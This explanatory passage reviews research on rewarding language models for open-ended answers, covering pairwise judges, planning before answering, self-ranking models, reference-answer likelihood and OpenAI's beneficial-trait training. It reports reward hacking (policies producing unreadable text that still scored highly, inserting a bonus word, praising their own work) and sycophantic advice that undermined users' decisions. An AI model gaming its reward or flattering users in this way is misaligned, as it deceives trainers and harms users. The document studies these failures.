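Asking users for ratings later might help. According to The Decoder, Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found some that had undermined the user's ability to make decisions. Users had at first rated such conversations positively. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat records only that first reaction. Ratings collected weeks later might better reflect the quality of the advice, but they would be slow to gather and hard to connect to one answer.

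A trainer could also use judgments from people other than the user. The Reddit verdicts came from strangers with no stake in the conflict, so they are less likely to be biased towards the person asking. They are still opinions, and a trainer would have to include posts whose authors the community found blameless, because otherwise the policy could earn full reward by criticising everyone. Cheng and colleagues propose their measure for auditing models before release and do not test it as a reward.

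A rubric can also help counteract sycophancy if its author can state in advance what good advice should contain. In the experiments, sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so the rubric could include an item that rewards mentioning it. Researchers have also developed substitutes for a verifier that don't need criteria for each prompt.

### Judging answers against each other

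Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, a study from Alibaba, replaced the usual reward model with a judge that compares two pieces of writing. The judge first writes principles suited to the request, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each piece. It learned to do this in two steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote sample critiques for 1,000 pairs of texts with known preferences, each shown in both orders. The researchers kept the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the known preference both times, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the critiques.
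2. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge with +1 for scoring the preferred text higher and −1 for scoring it lower, with less reward for a narrow margin.

The policy learned from this judge through a variant of GRPO called bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO). The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the trainer picks one at random as the reference. The judge compares every answer with it, and the advantage is

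$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if answer } i \text{ scores above the reference} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A very good or very bad reference would give nearly every answer the same advantage, so the trainer discards a prompt if the absolute value of the average advantage exceeds 0.6.

The four answers A to D from earlier sections have preference scores of 2, 5, 6 and 1. If C is the reference, all four get −1 and the trainer discards the group. Averaged over the other three choices of reference, the advantages are −0.33 for A, +0.33 for B, +1 for C and −1 for D. Because the method preserves the order of the answers but ignores the distances between their scores, an answer that gets an extreme score by exploiting the judge gains no more than one that wins narrowly.

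Jia and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on an ordinary reward model. They used WritingBench, a public benchmark, and an in-house score from a separate reward model that they say agrees well with human ratings.

| Starting model | Reward | WritingBench | In-house score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| | Ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| | Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |
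| Fine-tuned model | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| | Ordinary reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| | Pairwise judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The policy trained from the base model on the ordinary reward model got the best WritingBench score, but the run failed. Early in training, the policy began to produce largely unreadable text, which still scored highly. Its responses also devoted an average of 417 units of length to explaining or praising its own work, compared with 58 for the policy trained with the pairwise judge.

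When training started from the fine-tuned model, the two rewards gave closer results. In a human comparison of 166 pairs of answers, the version trained with the pairwise judge won 28, lost 18 and tied 120 against the version trained with the ordinary reward model. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The pairwise-judge version clearly improved on the fine-tuned model it started from, winning 47 comparisons and losing 13. The experiment changed both the judge and the algorithm, so it doesn't show which one made training more stable.

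The pairwise judge was less accurate than the ordinary reward model. On 1,036 pairs of creative and cultural texts, it agreed with the known preference 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the reward model. On everyday texts such as messages to friends, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%. The judge had trained on far fewer pairs, and the researchers stopped its training early because they had to discard over 95% of the prompts as uninformative. Evidently, a less accurate score can be safer to train on if it is harder to exploit.

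Jia and colleagues describe the judge's output as a verifiable reward, although the only thing checked was whether the judge reproduced preference labels. Its critiques may point out a plot hole or an ignored instruction, but training rewards them only for leading to the preferred answer. The reward is therefore still a preference, though in a more robust form. If the labels favoured advice that takes the user's side, the judge would learn to favour it too.

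### Reasoning before the answer

Bhaskar and colleagues kept an ordinary reward model but had the policy write a plan before its answer, a method called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The reward model scores only the answer. They trained on about 7,500 requests from real users. Each model had a counterpart that learned from the same prompts and reward but did not write a plan. The chat score below averages three benchmarks, all judged by language models.

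| Starting model | Chat, no plan | Chat, with plan | Creative writing, no plan | Creative writing, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |

Planning raised the chat score in all four cases and the creative-writing score in three. After training, the model tended to list the user's constraints first, group related ideas and return to earlier parts of the plan to revise them. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the version with a plan 62% of the time. That supports the automated results, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

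Simply prompting Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before answering lowered its average on two chat benchmarks and creative writing from 39.2 to 20.7. Scoring the plan along with the answer also lowered the overall average of the Llama-3.1-8B model, from 42.1 to 36.4. The reward model had been trained on finished answers, so its scores for plans were probably unreliable.

The choice of reward model mattered more than the plan. Before reinforcement learning, the planning version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.5 on chat. Training on ArmoRM, which supplies the preference score in RewardAgent, raised this only to 14.8 and lowered the creative-writing score from 75.1 to 63.3. Skywork's first reward model raised the chat score to 35.4, and its successor Skywork-V2, whose human labeling involved much more fact-checking, raised it to 39.0.

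Bhaskar and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that a strong reward model can improve chat while maintaining other skills. With Skywork-V2 as the reward model, the planning model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 to 47.7. Preference training also failed to teach the model to follow exact instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests this skill, fell from 56.0 to 36.4 with the first Skywork model as the reward. The researchers suggest that a preference model has trouble telling whether an answer obeyed a rule such as "do not use commas".

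A plan also helps a policy find flaws in its reward. To test this, the researchers added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward for any answer containing the word "absolutely". The table shows how often the word appeared during training.

| Training step | No plan | With plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The two versions also picked up different habits without any artificial bonus. The version without a plan added an average of 6.8 bullet points per answer, compared with 3.1 for the planning version. The share of answers containing self-praise rose by 22 percentage points with a plan and 11 without. The share ending with an invitation to keep chatting rose by 23 points with a plan and 18 without. DeepSeek kept R1's preference stage short because it had seen reward hacking in longer runs, and these results suggest that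 reward hacking may start sooner in a reasoning model.

RLMT uses the same preference score as before, so the reward contains no new information about substance. The plan can still improve the substance of an answer by helping the policy use what it has already learned, provided the reward model scores the improved answer higher. On a request for advice, the plan could cover the other person's side or what the user wants to hear. If the reward model gives higher scores to affirming answers, training would reinforce the second kind of plan.

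### A model that ranks its own answers

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, removed the separate reward model altogether. URPO (unified reward and policy optimization) trains one model to answer prompts and to judge answers, using three kinds of data in the same GRPO run:

1. On maths and coding problems, a program checks the answer.
2. On preference data, the model scores several answers to the same prompt, and its reward measures how well its ranking matches the known one.
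3. On open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers, reads them all in one new prompt and scores them. These scores become the rewards.

For the preference data, the reward is Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two rankings of $N$ answers:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

If the known order is X, Y, Z and the model ranks them X, Z, Y, two pairs agree and one doesn't, so the reward is 1/3. The first 100 training steps use only checkable problems and preference data, so that the model learns to judge before it scores its own work.

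The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers, and RewardBench measures how often a model ranks the better of two answers first.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Maths average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| GRPO with a separate judge | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 (the judge) |
| URPO, all three kinds of data | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |
| URPO without open-ended prompts | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
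| URPO without checkable problems | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| URPO without preference data | – | – | 62.39 |

URPO did better on both open-ended requests and maths than the same kind of training with a separate judge. The AlpacaEval gain also appeared with two other base models, at 2.5 and 5.3 points, but the maths gain was smaller with one of them and absent with the other. The abstract gives scores of 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 85.15 on RewardBench, but those come from two different training mixtures. The model that scored 85.15 on RewardBench, which tests it as a judge, scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval.

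In the last row of the table, where the model trained without preference data, its RewardBench score rose only from 57.22 to 62.39, even though it still trained on checkable problems and ranked its own answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model needs human preference data before it can usefully reward itself. Continuing to train on labelled comparisons may also keep the judge from drifting. Dash and colleagues did much the same to stop a self-grading model from accepting nearly everything.

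Lu and colleagues also credit the reasoning problems with making the model a better judge, since it scored 85.15 and the separate judge scored 83.55. But URPO scored 84.70 without any checkable problems, so most of the gain did not depend on them. The gain was largest on difficult chat comparisons. On reasoning comparisons, where maths training should help most, the separate judge did slightly better, at 86.84 compared with 84.88.

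On open-ended prompts, self-ranking reproduces the preferences in the labelled data, because the model has no external check on its advice like the program that checks its maths. Sharing one set of weights could help the model apply its skill at catching maths errors to judging arguments, but these results only slightly support that.

### The likelihood of a reference answer

A trainer who has a good answer to a prompt but no program to compare it with others can reward the policy for making that answer likely. VeriFree, from the 2025 paper *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, does this for reasoning tasks. The policy writes its reasoning $z$, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer $y^*$. If only the exact text of the reference counts as correct, this equals the average reward from a verifier that checks for that text:

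$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the question is what a tariff is and the reference answer is "a tax on imports". If one line of reasoning makes those words 60% likely and another makes them 5% likely, the rewards are 0.60 and 0.05. A verifier would need many sampled answers to measure the same difference. The gradient of the average reward has two parts:

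$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

One part reinforces reasoning that leads to the reference answer. The other trains the model to write the reference answer after that reasoning, as supervised learning would.

Lu and colleagues list this paper among methods that use a model's own probabilities as rewards and need no external labels, but the reference answer is an external label. It provides the information about substance, so someone has to know, for example, that a tariff is a tax on imports. The other three substitutes have no comparable source of information for an open-ended prompt.

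The method works best when the answer is short and has few possible wordings. If a policy gives each token of a reference a probability of 0.8, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.33, while a 200-token letter has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Averaging the log-probability per token keeps the numbers manageable, but the reward still favours the reference letter's wording over equally good alternatives. Like a rule-based checker, it also gives little or no credit for a right answer in a different notation.

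A related reward uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation, to count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference. Bhaskar and colleagues compared their own models with published ones trained this way from the same base models. On three chat benchmarks and creative writing, the models trained on BLEU averaged 11.6 for Llama and 19.7 for Qwen, while those trained on the preference model averaged 24.0 and 30.2. The training data differed, and language models judged all four benchmarks, which favours a policy trained on a preference score. The comparison therefore shows that rewarding overlap with a reference is a weak way to raise a judge's scores, but it doesn't show which reward produced more accurate answers.

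For personal advice, a reference answer is one adviser's opinion. Rewarding a model for matching it could counter sycophancy if the adviser was willing to disagree with the user, but it would also penalise equally sensible alternatives. Like HERO's score for hard-to-verify maths, this reward is more useful when a right answer exists but is hard to recognise than when there is no single right answer.

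### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

A developer could also train on tasks with checkers and hope the benefit extends to tasks without them. Maths training seems to do little for chat. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same planning version of Llama-3.1-8B on chat prompts with the reward model, on maths problems with a checker, or on alternating batches of both.

| Training prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
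|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Maths only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Both | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Training on maths alone raised the maths score by about six points and barely changed either chat score. A version without a plan gave similar results, losing 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and gaining 3.2 on WildBench, whose scale runs from −100 to 100. This is better evidence than comparisons between released reasoning models, which differ in many ways besides their rewards. But it comes from one small model trained for 120 steps, and longer training might have a larger effect in either direction.

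Mixing the two kinds of prompt kept most of the maths gain and much of the chat gain. All the runs had the same number of steps, so the mixed run trained on chat for about half as many steps as the chat-only run. Its lower chat scores may be due more to that difference than to any conflict between the rewards.

URPO reports that training on checkable problems and preference rankings, without open-ended prompts, lowered the AlpacaEval score from 41.61 to 31.43. The model became much better at ranking answers, but this didn't make its own answers more appealing.

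OpenAI tested a different kind of transfer, from realistic situations with a clear target for behaviour to situations the training did not cover. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements across dozens of benchmarks. The training scenarios come from fields such as health, science and education, and target what the paper calls beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (accepting correction from people).

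The fullest public summary of the results is The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The researchers added a small share of "beneficial trait" scenarios to the usual reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, honesty, sycophancy, reward hacking, and physical and mental health. Training on health scenarios alone also improved results outside health, including on reward hacking, and training without health or science scenarios improved results on health. The trained model was harder to steer towards harmful behaviour with adversarial prompts or further training, and it still followed helpful instructions.

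If each evaluation were a coin flip, the chance of 44 or more improvements out of 53 would be less than one in a million. But many of the evaluations measure similar things, so they are not independent, and the count gives tiny and large improvements equal weight. OpenAI also carried out both the training and the evaluation. The tests that left out whole fields are stronger evidence, because memorising good answers about health would not explain why a model games its rewards less.

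This result is consistent with the one from maths. A maths checker rewards only a correct final answer, and a policy can learn to produce one without learning anything about how to treat a user. OpenAI's scenarios rewarded conduct that also matters in other conversations. But the researchers first had to decide which traits to reward, and those traits don't settle every question. A truthful model that cares about the user's well-being would be less likely to praise her for a decision she should regret, but it could still recommend either staying in a job or leaving it.
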